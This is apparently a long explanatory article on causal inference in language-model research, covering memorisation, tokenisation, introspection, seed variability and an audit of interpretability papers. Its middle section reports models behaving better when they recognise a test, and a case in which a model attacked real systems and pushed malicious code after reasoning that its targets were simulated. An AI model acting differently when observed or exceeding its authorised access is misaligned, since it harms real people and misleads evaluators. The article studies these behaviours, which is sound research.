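An earlier benchmark for testing whether a text was in a model's training data compared Wikipedia articles from before the model's cut-off date with later ones, instead of assigning articles to training at random. Clues about dates in the articles were enough to tell the two groups apart without using the model.

The lottery does not rule out interference, in which the copies of one text affect how well the model predicts another. To check for it, Wei and colleagues trained three smaller models, each with only the copyright texts, only the private information or only the test questions. The results matched those of the model with all three. This check can't detect interference between texts of the same kind, and there is some sign of it. Models with insertions did worse on the zero-copy questions from WinoGrande,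 a reasoning test, than models trained without any insertions, and slightly better on those from PopQA, a factual test. The zero-copy questions therefore don't show how the model would have performed without any insertions. The lottery still justifies comparing questions with 16 copies to questions with none, given the rest of the training data. But measuring the effect of inserting the whole test requires comparing two models instead of many questions within one model.

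The random assignment also doesn't show how the model stores what it memorises. Wei and colleagues trained another model on paraphrases of the biographies instead of exact copies. When there were many copies, the larger paraphrase model was better at supplying personal details from a name alone, so the form of the repetition matters as well as the amount. They suggest using the random biographies as canaries (planted texts that researchers can later look for) to find out whether particular weights store a given fact. That would require editing the model and making the assumptions that such edits depend on.

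### The order of the training text

A researcher who can't afford to train a model can sometimes use randomisation that the developer has already done. Training software normally shuffles the texts, so whether the model processes a given text early or late is random. In *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024) used this random order to measure memorisation in the Pythia models, whose developers had published the ordered training data and copies of the models saved during training.

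Lesci and colleagues wanted to know how much better a model predicts the texts it trained on at step g than it would have without training on them. One could compare these texts with held-out texts, which the model never trains on. This works if the held-out texts were chosen at random, but the two sets can differ for other reasons, for instance if a developer removes duplicates from only one of them. They therefore subtracted the gap between the model's predictions on the two sets just before step g. Here is the calculation with invented log-probabilities, where a higher number means a better prediction.

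| | Just before step g | At a later checkpoint c | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts used at step g | −50 | −40 | +10 |
| Held-out texts | −53 | −45 | +8 |

At the later checkpoint the gap is 5, but 3 of this existed before the model trained on the texts in the first row. The estimated effect of training on them is 10 − 8 = 2. In general,

effect = [Y(g, c) − Y(g, g−1)] − [Y(held-out, c) − Y(held-out, g−1)],

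where Y is the average log-probability of a set of texts at a checkpoint. Economists call this method difference-in-differences, and LaLonde's comparison of earnings growth was the same calculation. It needs two assumptions.

1. Parallel trends: without training on the texts in question, the model would have improved on both sets by the same amount.
2. No anticipation: training on a text has no effect before it happens.

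The first assumption was doubtful for LaLonde's trainees because their earnings dipped before they enrolled. Shuffled texts don't have that problem, but the assumption could still fail if the held-out texts had more near-copies elsewhere in the training data, because the model would then improve on them faster. The second assumption is safer for models than for people, because a text can't affect a model that hasn't processed it yet, whereas someone who expects a place on a course may stop looking for work.

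These models had between 70 million and 12 billion parameters. Lesci and colleagues found that the effect of many texts had faded by the end of the first pass through the data, and that the texts seen last had the strongest effect. Larger models memorised more and for longer. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), who developed the models, had reported in *Pythia* that training order made little difference to memorisation. Lesci and colleagues suspected that the results differed because the two studies used different measures and statistical methods.

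Wei and colleagues have since assigned the timing themselves, in six billion-parameter models. When they inserted the texts only during the first quarter of training, the finished model had not memorised them, but when they did so only during the last quarter, it had memorised more than a model with the copies spread throughout training. This agrees with the earlier finding about order. But the unit here is a whole training run, and there was only one run for each timing. Attributing the difference to timing therefore assumes that two runs with the same timing would have given similar results.

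### Either side of a cut-off

Sometimes a known rule, rather than a lottery, decides the treatment. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025) used such a rule in *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* to study tokenisers, the software that cuts text into tokens. Every tokeniser has a fixed vocabulary. If "hello" is in it, the model handles the word as one token, and otherwise it may receive "he" and "llo". They asked how much the difference changes the probability that a model gives to the same five characters.

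Comparing all the words in the vocabulary with words outside it would be misleading, because tokenisers favour frequent character sequences. But common tokenisers add subwords one at a time. Byte-pair encoding, for example, starts with single characters, joins the most frequent pair of neighbouring units into a new subword, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a size the developer chose in advance, such as 32,000. Running it for longer shows which subwords would have come next. The subwords ranked 31,990 and 32,010 should be about equally frequent, and they fall on opposite sides of the cutoff only because of the round number the developer chose.

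Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design. In essentials, Lesci and colleagues fitted

average log-probability = f(rank) + ψ × (1 if the subword is in the vocabulary, otherwise 0),

where f describes how the outcome changes with rank, and ψ is the jump at the cut-off. They used a straight line for f and a window of 5,000 subwords around the cut-off. The main assumption is continuity. If no subword in the window were in the vocabulary, the average outcome would change smoothly with rank and would not jump at 32,000, and the same would hold if all of them were in it. The assumption would fail if the developer had looked down the list and stopped where the useful subwords ran out.

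In a model with 57 million parameters, the average log-probability at the cut-off was −7.72 for subwords in the vocabulary and −10.60 for those outside it. This jump of 2.88 means that being in the vocabulary makes the same characters more than 17 times as probable. In a model with 850 million parameters, the jump was about 1, or a factor of 2.7. The estimates were unstable with windows narrower than 500 subwords but stable with at least 1,000 on each side. More flexible curves for f gave similar results.

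This estimate is design-based in the economists' sense, but it is also partly model-based, because nobody randomised anything and the straight line has to describe the outcomes on both sides of the cutoff. Narrowing the window makes the estimate depend less on the line but leaves fewer subwords. The estimate is local to subwords near the 32,000th place, just as an estimate that uses a lottery as an instrument is local to compliers. Lesci and colleagues think it may extend further, because the outcome hardly changed with rank within the window.

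The jump at the cut-off does not explain why a single token is more probable. The model might lose some probability at each of two predictions, or it might learn a more useful vector for a word that has its own token. Either would produce the jump, so choosing between them requires evidence from inside the model.

### Preferences drawn at random

Training can also assign something closer to an internal process. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to have preferences that no one could have guessed, then asked the models to describe them. They invented 100 decision-makers, such as Macbeth shopping for a flat, who each choose between two options that differ in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. For each decision-maker, they drew a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute, and the preferred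 option was the one with the higher weighted total.

They fine-tuned each model on 50 choices per decision-maker, without stating the attribute weights. They then used 50 new choices to estimate the weights the model had learned. They also asked the model how heavily it was weighting each attribute, using separate conversations so that it could not work out the answer from its earlier choices.

| Correlation between | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
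|---|---|---|
| Assigned weights and learned weights | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Learned weights and reported weights | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Learned weights and the original model's reports | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Learned and reported weights, after training on other accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The figures of 0.54 and 0.50 compare the reports with the learned weights, not the randomly drawn ones. This suits the question of whether a model accurately describes what it does, but the learned weights are themselves an outcome of training. If a model had kept some of its common-sense preferences, such as liking large flats, these could influence both its choices and its reports and make the two agree. The third row addresses this concern by showing that the original models, which had common sense but not the new preferences, gave reports almost unrelated to the learned weights. Training on the choices therefore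 seems to have caused the models to report their new preferences with moderate accuracy.

It is less clear how the models produce these reports. The reports might draw on the same internal preferences that drive a model's choices, or fine-tuning might have separately taught the model to make certain choices and to describe itself in a certain way. Plunkett and colleagues say that they did not test whether the models were introspecting, and *Can LLMs Introspect?* also notes that the reports may come from stored self-knowledge.

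Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM Introspection Need to Rule Out Causal Bypassing*, call the second possibility causal bypassing. A model trained to take risks may also learn the fact "I am risk-seeking", and would then keep reporting this even if it were no longer risk-seeking. This violates the exclusion restriction, as the encouraging letter did in the city's course lottery. Drawing the preferences at random does not help, because the same training examples could produce both the choices and the reports. Morris and Plunkett thought that concept injection avoided the problem when the model reports only that something has been injected, but they later added a note that even this might not avoid it.

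A related test has the same ambiguity. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to begin its answers to certain prompts with randomly generated labels. The model could then predict the first or second word of its own answers, although it had never been trained to make such predictions. According to the paper, the model learned to associate each prompt with its label and also used this association to answer questions about the prompt.

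### Where the preferences are stored

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated the preference experiment with open models and looked for the internal route. They trained adapters, small sets of extra weights, on Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters. All the models learned to make the right choices, but only the largest began to report the new preferences accurately. In the models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, reports were negatively correlated with choices, which remains unexplained.

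The largest model learned to choose according to its assigned weights well before it could accurately report the weights it had learned. At training step 1,000, the correlation between learned and assigned weights was 0.82, but the correlation between reported and learned weights was 0.25. A model can therefore have preferences that it cannot describe accurately. By step 3,000 the two correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83, although the training had included no reports.

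Atkinson and colleagues removed adapter layers one after another and found that the later checkpoint depended on layers five or six places earlier than the first checkpoint did. They suspected that a model can describe its preferences only if it stores them early enough for existing language mechanisms to use. To test this, they trained adapters on only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers of a 40-layer model, and it reported its preferences much more accurately than when they trained adapters on all 40. Because they assigned where the learning could happen, this is better evidence about the internal route than the random weights alone, but it doesn't show that the model uses the same stored preference to report as it does to choose.

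For that question, they trained 32 more pairs of adapters, each pair for one new character. The two adapters in a pair had the same data and starting weights, but one was built on the early checkpoint and the other on the late one. They then estimated how much each part of an adapter contributed to choosing and how much it contributed to reporting. The similarity between these two patterns of contributions averaged 0.34 for adapters on the late checkpoint, which reported accurately, and 0.08 for those on the early one. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is 0.16 to 0.36.

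However, all 32 pairs share the same two checkpoints, so the interval describes variation between characters, not what would happen if someone repeated the original training. The late checkpoint also had three times as much training, which may have changed more than the accuracy of its reports. In a second family of models, an accurate adapter for a Gemma model with 31 billion parameters showed the same dependence on early layers, but accurate reporting did not appear late in training the way it had in Qwen3.

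Shared components are consistent with choices and reports drawing on one stored preference, but the same components could also hold two separate pieces of information. A more direct test would change the stored preference during a run and check whether the choice and the report change together. This test would need the same assumptions about directions and natural states as other edits.

### The same training with another seed

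Using many texts or characters can make an experiment on one model precise, but it does not show whether another training run would produce the same mechanism. To find out, researchers can repeat the training with different random seeds, the numbers that determine random choices such as the starting weights. Each run is then one unit, and the estimand is the share of runs in which the mechanism appears.

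Suppose the mechanism appears in all of n runs with independently drawn seeds. If its true share is p, this happens with probability pⁿ, so at 95% confidence the share could be as low as

p = 0.05^(1/n).

| Runs, all with the mechanism | Lowest share consistent with the result |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 9 | 72% |
| 59 | 95% |

A mechanism found in one model could therefore be absent from most models trained in the same way. Adding more prompts does not improve the figure in the first row, because the results all come from the same training run.

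Whether a mechanism recurs across seeds depends on how one describes it. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, studied GPT-2 small and five models with the same architecture that differed from one another only in their seeds. All six were at least 98.9% accurate on the task with Mary and John. The researchers copied activations between prompts for all 16,384 subsets of the 14 most influential attention heads, looking for the smallest subset that carried the answer in more than 95% of cases. Some of the five models needed two heads and others needed three. In one model, the number went from two to three and back during the second half of training. The sharp cutoff exaggerates some of these differences, because subsets that succeed in 94.9% and 95.1% of cases fall on opposite sides of it.

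Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, found more regularity in a simpler mechanism, heads that attend to the previous token. He examined nine seeds at each of four sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. These heads tended to appear after about 1,000 training steps at every size, but their position in the network varied more. A head's number within its layer is arbitrary, so a claim that "head 9.9 copies the name" is unlikely to hold in another run, though "some later head copies the name" might. Trott measured where heads attend but did not remove them, so his results do not yet show whether their effect on the output is equally regular. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) also reports very similar large-scale structure in four seeds of a small model, along with differences whose cause is unknown.

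The seed is easy to randomise, but changing it affects the whole network. If the models that need three heads also gave worse answers on some other task, the extra head might not be the reason, because the seed could have caused both. Repeated runs can show how often a mechanism and a behaviour occur together, but researchers still have to intervene on the mechanism to show that it causes the behaviour.

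Whether other seeds matter depends on the claim. An engineer who wants to know how a deployed model works needs evidence from that model, and a different mechanism in another run would not refute a claim about it. Lesci and colleagues make this distinction for memorisation. Training many models with and without a text and averaging the results measures how strongly an architecture tends to memorise that text, whereas their method concerns a particular trained model.

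The wider question can't be answered for the largest models because repeating their training takes too much computation. The Hubble project used about 200,000 GPU-hours, and its largest models had only 8 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens of training text. Llama 3, a family of models from Meta, was trained on 15 trillion tokens, 30 times as many. Even if a mechanism appeared in all of nine such runs, it could still be missing from a quarter of all possible runs. Researchers can study seeds in small models instead, but they then have to assume that size doesn't affect the mechanism. Size affected even Trott's simple heads, which appeared earlier and attended more strongly to the previous token in larger models.

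## One claim under four designs: does suspicion of a test change behaviour?

Researchers have used prompts, edits and training to study the claim that a model behaves better because it internally represents its situation as a test. Developers decide whether to release a model partly by how it behaves in tests. If the claim is true, a model may look safer in those tests than it will be in use.

For a given prompt, let Y(1) be the model's misconduct if it represents the situation as a test and Y(0) its misconduct if it does not. The claim is that Y(1) is lower than Y(0) on average over some population of prompts. Nobody knows exactly which activations make up this representation, so researchers either observe how it varies or assign something they hope will change it.

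### How often models voice suspicion

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests new models before release. Its alignment tests look for harmful or unauthorised conduct. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in 96% of cases in these tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in such a test. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that let people oversee AI agents are weakening, some faster than expected.

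Suppose the model voiced suspicion of a test in 96 of 100 runs and behaved well in all 100. Only the other four runs show how it behaves without voicing suspicion, leaving almost nothing to compare. Without further assumptions, if it had never voiced suspicion, it could have misbehaved in anywhere from 0 to 96% of the runs.

When suspicion is less common, analysts can compare runs with and without it, but the prompt confounds the comparison. Whatever makes a scenario look artificial may also change how likely the model is to misbehave. For example, a hypothetical model whose suspicion has no effect on its behaviour might be tested 1,000 times on crude scenarios and 1,000 times on realistic ones.

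| Scenario | Runs with suspicion | Misconduct in these | Runs without suspicion | Misconduct in these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crude | 900 | 18 (2%) | 100 | 2 (2%) |
| Realistic | 100 | 12 (12%) | 900 | 108 (12%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 30 (3%) | 1,000 | 110 (11%) |

The misconduct rate is 8 percentage points lower in the runs with suspicion, but differences between the scenarios account for all of that gap. If the crude scenarios had been the more tempting ones, the same comparison could have hidden a real reduction in misconduct caused by suspicion.

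Repeating a single prompt removes this problem. A model normally picks each word partly at random, so it may mention a test in some runs and not in others. At the word where two runs diverge, the model chooses at random with known probabilities. But if an analyst sorts finished runs by whether they mention a test, the two groups also differ in what the model wrote before that point. If the model had just written that the request was dangerous, that thought could have led to both the suspicion and the refusal.

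Researchers can also insert or delete the sentences that voice suspicion. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) describes two such studies with different results. Schoen and colleagues found that these edits changed how often models took covert actions, while Knecht and colleagues found at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. Both studies estimate the effect of the written text, which is the effect of recognising a test only if deleting the sentence also removes the recognition.

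That is doubtful, because models often recognise tests without mentioning it. When AISI asked the models after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 raised the subject unprompted 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, published with the model in April 2026, reports Anthropic's search for unspoken recognition of a test. Anthropic used a tool that describes activations in English to examine automated audits, in which another AI model takes the target through an invented scenario. About 7.6% of the target's turns showed signs of recognition, mostly unspoken, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. In 465 transcripts of internal programming work, only seven of about 2,700 turns showed such signs. Some audit scenarios, such as those involving a threatened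 shutdown, produced especially high rates, but Anthropic saw no obvious difference in the model's conduct there. This is weak evidence against an effect, because shutdown scenarios differ from others in ways besides how artificial they look.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts scored at least 6 out of 10 for evaluation awareness, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. A score of 6 means that the internal readouts connect the suspicion to a concrete choice. This is a causal claim, but the AI judge that makes it sees only a run in which the model was suspicious, not what the model would have done without the suspicion. In cheema's view, the system card gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of suspicion's effect on the model's behaviour.

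Anthropic's *System Card* for Mythos 5.1 (2026) describes runs in which the model internally treated a conversation as a test, never said so, and behaved well. In other runs, it seemed to recognise that it was being tested on whether it would refuse, and complied anyway. Anthropic chose these transcripts mainly because its monitoring had flagged them as concerning, so they cannot show which pattern is more common.

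### Changing how the scenario looks

An evaluator can write a more and a less realistic version of each scenario and choose at random which one the model gets. The difference in misconduct between the two versions is then a design-based estimate of the effect of the wording. Li and colleagues, whose benchmark Donnelly and colleagues use, distinguish how recognisable a test is from how much recognising it changes a model's behaviour. Getting from the effect of the wording to the effect of recognition requires the same steps as in the city's course lottery, with the wording as the offer and recognition as attendance.

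Donnelly and colleagues measured how a prompt's wording affects whether a model recognises it as a test. They trained Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, to add a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it takes the prompt for a test. The sign marks a judgement that models often leave unstated. The researchers then ran the same sets of prompts with and without a statement that the interaction was an evaluation. The table shows how often the sign appeared in some of these sets.

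| Prompts | Without the statement | With the statement | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests (HarmBench) | 5.0% | 94.3% | 89.3 |
| Real users' conversations (WildChat) | 14.8% | 62.1% | 47.3 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 99.7% | 99.9% | 0.2 |
| Harmful tasks for agents (AgentHarm) | 0.0% | 6.3% | 6.3 |
| Scenarios that tempt an agent to misbehave (Agentic Misalignment) | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.2 |

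The statement has a large effect on short harmful requests but very little on the agent scenarios. It may fail to convince the model in those scenarios, or the model may recognise the test but omit the sign during a long task. Either way, this wording would be a poor instrument for studying agent behaviour, because the analyst would have to divide by an effect close to zero.

The sign measures only recognition, so the calculation also needs the statement's effect on conduct. Suppose the statement reduced misconduct on HarmBench by 10 points. Dividing by 0.893 gives a reduction of 11.2 points, which is the average effect of recognition on the prompts where the statement changes whether the model recognises the test.

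That result would depend on the statement affecting behaviour only by changing whether the model recognises a test. A sentence about evaluation might also remind the model of its rules. Realistic details can have side effects too, such as making a fraud look easier or its victim more sympathetic.

With ordinary models, recognition is also hard to measure. Suppose a more realistic scenario lowers recognition from 80% to 40% and raises misconduct by 4 points. Recognition then lowers misconduct by 4 / 0.4 = 10 points. If the model mentions only a quarter of the tests it recognises, an analyst who counts only these mentions will see a fall from 20% to 10% and calculate 4 / 0.1 = 40 points, four times the true effect.

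### Inhibiting the representation

For the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic also edited activations during audits. It built three mean-difference vectors from prompts about an agent recognising that it is being tested, outputs being monitored, and an agent behaving differently when observed. It subtracted each vector at every layer, at a strength of about a tenth of the typical activation vector's size in the middle of the model.

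Subtracting any of the three made the model voice less suspicion and moderately increased misconduct. The largest increase was in cooperation with users who wanted to misuse the model. Deception of users and cooperation with harmful operator instructions rose less, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception. Effects on power-seeking and self-preservation were limited. Even with the edits, the model misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 did without them. Anthropic ran these experiments on an early version of Mythos Preview. The discussion of reliability in the Mythos 5.1 card relies on readouts and reports no such edits.

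The estimand is the average effect on misconduct of subtracting a particular vector, at this strength, in these scenarios. It includes the effect of the auditing model's reactions, since each message it sends depends on the target's last reply. We can interpret this as the effect of recognising a test only if we assume that subtracting the vector removes recognition and nothing else that matters, and that the resulting states, which may be unnatural, don't change behaviour for other reasons.

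An edit of this size might make any model more compliant by disturbing its computation, whatever the vector's direction. To check this, the researcher can run a placebo test called a random-direction control, which repeats the experiment with vectors of the same length in random directions. If the disturbance alone were enough, these vectors would also make the model more compliant.

A random direction is almost unrelated to any particular concept. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, its typical cosine similarity to a given direction is 1/√4096, or about 0.016. This makes it a good placebo, but a larger effect than the placebo's is only weak evidence that the concept matters, because later layers may respond more to any direction in which activations ordinarily vary than to a random one.

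Anthropic used a stricter placebo. It built its "random" vectors from pairs of neutral sentences, such as one about a train arriving at a station and one about a train leaving it, so the comparison also tests whether any vector built from contrasting sentences would have the effect. The placebo vectors' effects were smaller than the main result or not statistically significant.

As with the random networks, the number of placebos matters. The test-awareness vector would have to have a larger effect than at least 19 of them for a p-value of 5%, and Anthropic says only that it used several.

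A placebo can also be too similar to the vector it is meant to check. *SteerCheck* (2026) examines what controls are necessary to credit an effect to a labelled direction, including controls built in the same way as the real vector but with random signs. Suppose a vector is the average of 100 differences between prompts, and each difference has a part of length 1 along the concept and an unrelated part of length 3. If a coin toss decides the sign of each difference, the two parts of the average shrink to about 0.1 and 0.3. After the researcher stretches the control to full length, its similarity to the concept, ignoring sign, is still about

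0.1 / √(0.1² + 0.3²) = 0.32.

Using more pairs doesn't help, because both parts shrink at the same rate. A single control of this kind would therefore also change the concept in one direction or the other.

None of these placebos rules out a different concept carried by the same direction, which is the same problem as with the two cholesterol drugs. Prompts about an agent that recognises a test may also tend to describe an agent that is wary of being tricked. If subtracting the vector makes the model less wary, the model should help more with misuse, where Anthropic found the largest effect, and would probably also voice less suspicion. The agreement among the three vectors doesn't rule this out, since wariness could be part of all of them.

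One way to check whether a vector is named correctly is to test whether activity along it tracks recognition from one prompt to the next. Donnelly and colleagues tried this on their model with ten linear probes, one of them based on a direction from Anthropic, and two other kinds of method. None reliably predicted when the section sign would appear. Yet one of the ten directions steered the model effectively, so success in steering is not good evidence that a direction measures recognition. They built the methods on the original Qwen model and applied them to the retrained one, so Anthropic's vectors in Claude may not fail in the same way.

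There is better evidence that steering can reveal a dependence when one exists. Hua and colleagues trained a model to write Python type hints (optional labels in code) only when it was being evaluated. Steering it towards deployment made it write them less often. But in ordinary models, Abdelnabi and Salem found that steering test awareness changed safety-relevant behaviour by different amounts, and in different directions, depending on the model.

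### Training the tendency up or down

Training can change how a model responds to tests in general, without anyone editing its activations while it runs. Donnelly and colleagues cite work by Deckenbach and colleagues suggesting that models that learn about evaluations during training may behave more safely even when they never mention being evaluated. The direct estimand is the effect of the training material on behaviour. Attributing that effect to test recognition assumes that the material teaches the model to recognise tests and doesn't improve its behaviour in any other way. This is hard to ensure, because a text that explains how a safety test works is likely to explain which answers pass.

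Donnelly and colleagues trained their model to stop discussing evaluations in its reasoning, and the results show how much voiced suspicion can change while recognition remains common. The share of exam questions on which the model mentioned a test question fell from 34.5% before training to 17.0% after, although the trained model used the section sign on 99.7% of exam questions. On HarmBench, mentions of an evaluator's intent fell from 14.0% to 0.5%. Because the original model had no reason to use the sign, the figures don't show whether training also changed recognition. They also come from a single training run.

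Comparing successive models is even less informative. After Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real developer's project during an AISI test, Anthropic and AISI tested other models in similar situations, and both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of being evaluated. The comparison can't settle the question, because successive models differ in many aspects of their training and nobody varied awareness separately. A developer could vary it separately only by training versions of one model that differed only in their tendency to recognise tests.

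### Being graded and being in a simulation

Most of this evidence links awareness of being tested to more refusals of harmful requests. Aranguri and Bloom found that models that voice this awareness often score as safer, inhibiting it made Mythos Preview more willing to help with misuse, and Deckenbach and colleagues' training results fit the same pattern. But a general wariness that accompanies recognition could produce all three results, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems that recognition itself changes behaviour.

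Evidence from cybersecurity tests points the other way. In the AISI test, Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and AISI had deliberately left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation and found that the model often concluded, with invalid justifications, that the people it was targeting were simulated. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation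 without internet access, but a configuration error made this untrue. All four cases involved this instruction, so they provide no comparison with models that did not receive it.

These results need not contradict each other, because "this is a test" can mean two things. A model may represent that someone will grade its conduct, which is a reason to behave well, or that the people and systems around it are not real, which removes a reason not to attack them. In Rubin's terms, recognising a test is a treatment with hidden versions, and its average effect depends on how often each version occurs. This might also help explain why steering test awareness changed behaviour in different directions in different models. A factorial experiment could separate the two versions by independently varying whether a scenario mentions grading and whether it presents the people and systems as real.

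However, the belief in a simulation may not have caused the attacks. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Its reasoning about simulations may therefore have been a justification for attacks it would have made anyway. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers, and recommend that evaluators treat misconduct as important evidence of misalignment even when the model reasoned that it was in a simulation.

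## What published papers say about their assumptions

Economists expect a paper that reports a causal effect to state the assumptions that identify the effect. Lin and Liu (2026) propose the same rule for research on the inner workings of AI models in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*. To show the need for this rule, they examined whether published papers already state their assumptions.

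### Ten papers and thirty abstracts

Lin and Liu picked ten papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probing, and one person searched the main text of each. By that person's coding, no paper had a section devoted to identification assumptions, six discussed some assumptions, and four stated none. Five papers offered a validation score instead, and three more partly did so. A validation score, such as the share of a behaviour that a circuit preserves, measures how well an explanation does on a test.

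The ten papers were chosen deliberately, and Lin and Liu don't treat the counts as estimates for the whole field. Even if the papers had been a random sample, finding no such section in any of them would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with up to 26% of all papers having one.

Two people then independently coded 30 papers and again found no section dedicated to assumptions. Between 19 and 26 of the papers used a validation score in place of assumptions, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the coders' disagreements. But the coders saw only titles, abstracts and details such as the year and venue. Abstracts rarely mention that a paper has a section on its assumptions, so the coders would probably have found none even if such sections existed. A paper whose abstract reports a validation score may also explain at length in the full text what the score can't show. Lin and Liu acknowledge that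 nobody read the full texts for this part, but still call the absence of dedicated sections their robust finding.

The coders also often disagreed. They gave the same label for disclosure to 57% of the papers. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, subtracts the agreement that two people would reach by chance if they used each label as often as these coders did. Here that is about 42%, so

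kappa = (0.57 − 0.42) / (1 − 0.42) = 0.26,

where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no better than chance. The coders disagreed about whether informal remarks on limitations count as partial disclosure. Lin and Liu think this strengthens their case, because clearly stated assumptions would have been easy to code. However, the coders never saw the pages where authors would have stated them. In a further re-coding of the 30 papers, agreement on disclosure with the earlier labels was close to chance, with a kappa of 0.08.

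In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues used a language model to extract 186 claims from the full texts of 50 papers and compare the wording of each with its evidence, using the ladder of association, intervention and counterfactual. About 53% of the claims could be read as stronger than the method supports, or 47% without those that could be read that way only because of conventional phrases such as "the circuit". The rate was about the same in abstracts as elsewhere, so lack of space doesn't explain the strong wording.

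These figures also depend on the coding. When seven models classified the same claims, the share they judged too strong ranged from 34% to 66%. The coding instructions put "encodes" on the highest rung, but the checklist Joshi and colleagues offer authors puts "X encodes Y" on the lowest. An author who trained a probe and wrote that a layer "encodes" sentiment would therefore pass the checklist but count as overclaiming in the study. Joshi and colleagues stress that they measured how readers could interpret the wording, and that a high rate of overclaiming doesn't make the findings untrustworthy.

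### Checking the audit against the papers

Lin and Liu misdescribe some of the papers they coded. They write that *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) attributed behaviour to features in GPT-2, but it studies a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. They also code it as having no explicit statement of assumptions, but Bricken and colleagues say they are agnostic about whether models are really composed of features, conjecture that an autoencoder of unlimited size would find an ideal set of features, and warn that results from such a simple model may not extend to larger ones.

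Bricken and colleagues also tested a concern that an autoencoder's features might reflect patterns in the text that the model never uses, since the autoencoder learns only from activations. When they removed a feature for Arabic script while the model ran, the model got worse at predicting Arabic characters.

Lin and Liu say the autoencoder papers in their sample could not anticipate the later evidence against stable, indivisible features because they had not stated the assumptions that this evidence challenged. But Bricken and colleagues had already reported that features split. Their smallest autoencoder had one feature for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, and a larger one had three.

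Lin and Liu describe the Mary and John study even less accurately. They say that Wang and colleagues patched 10 heads, but the circuit has 26. They also fault Wang and colleagues for never addressing Makelov and colleagues' concern about parallel pathways. But Wang and colleagues posted their paper in November 2022, a year before Makelov and colleagues posted theirs, and the later paper is about patching learned directions rather than whole heads.

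Wang and colleagues had raised a similar concern themselves. They imagined a model with two identical circuits, either of which is enough to do the task, and designed their completeness test to catch explanations that include only one of them. Lin and Liu record in their table that the paper has no falsifiability test. But the circuit failed the hardest version of the completeness test, and Wang and colleagues say in their introduction that it did not pass the most challenging tests.

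These mistakes don't affect the number of dedicated sections, but they show that this number is a poor measure of whether authors disclose weaknesses. A list of assumptions would still help readers, who now have to gather the caveats from several parts of a paper.

### What a good score leaves open

Lin and Liu are more convincing about the principle behind the audit, that "validation is not identification." A good score does not by itself show why the result supports one explanation over its rivals.

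Wang and colleagues compared their 26-head circuit with a smaller one that leaves out, among others, the backup name movers and the heads that lower the right name's score. The smaller circuit's logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's 3.56, while the 26-head circuit's was 0.46 away. By this measure the smaller circuit is the better explanation, since it preserves 97% of the behaviour and the 26-head circuit preserves 87%. But when the researchers removed the same heads from the smaller circuit and from the full model, the model often did much better, because it still had heads that the smaller circuit lacked. The 26-head circuit performed about as well as the model in most of these comparisons, although both circuits failed the hardest test.

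In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's activations. Explanatory faithfulness is stricter, but more than one explanation may still meet it, since two algorithms matched the middle layer of the network that computes (x + y) × z.

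Lin and Liu's principle applies more to some causal claims than to others. If researchers make a claim only about an edit's average effect over randomly sampled prompts, the score estimates exactly that effect. They need assumptions about other pathways only if they also claim that the edited heads are the mechanism.

### Five requirements, applied to one circuit

Lin and Liu propose five requirements for any paper that makes a causal claim. The table applies them to Wang and colleagues' circuit, using the three assumptions Lin and Liu list for it.

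| Requirement | The Mary and John circuit |
|---|---|
| Say in the abstract whether the claim is causal | Yes: these 26 heads cause GPT-2 small to choose the right name |
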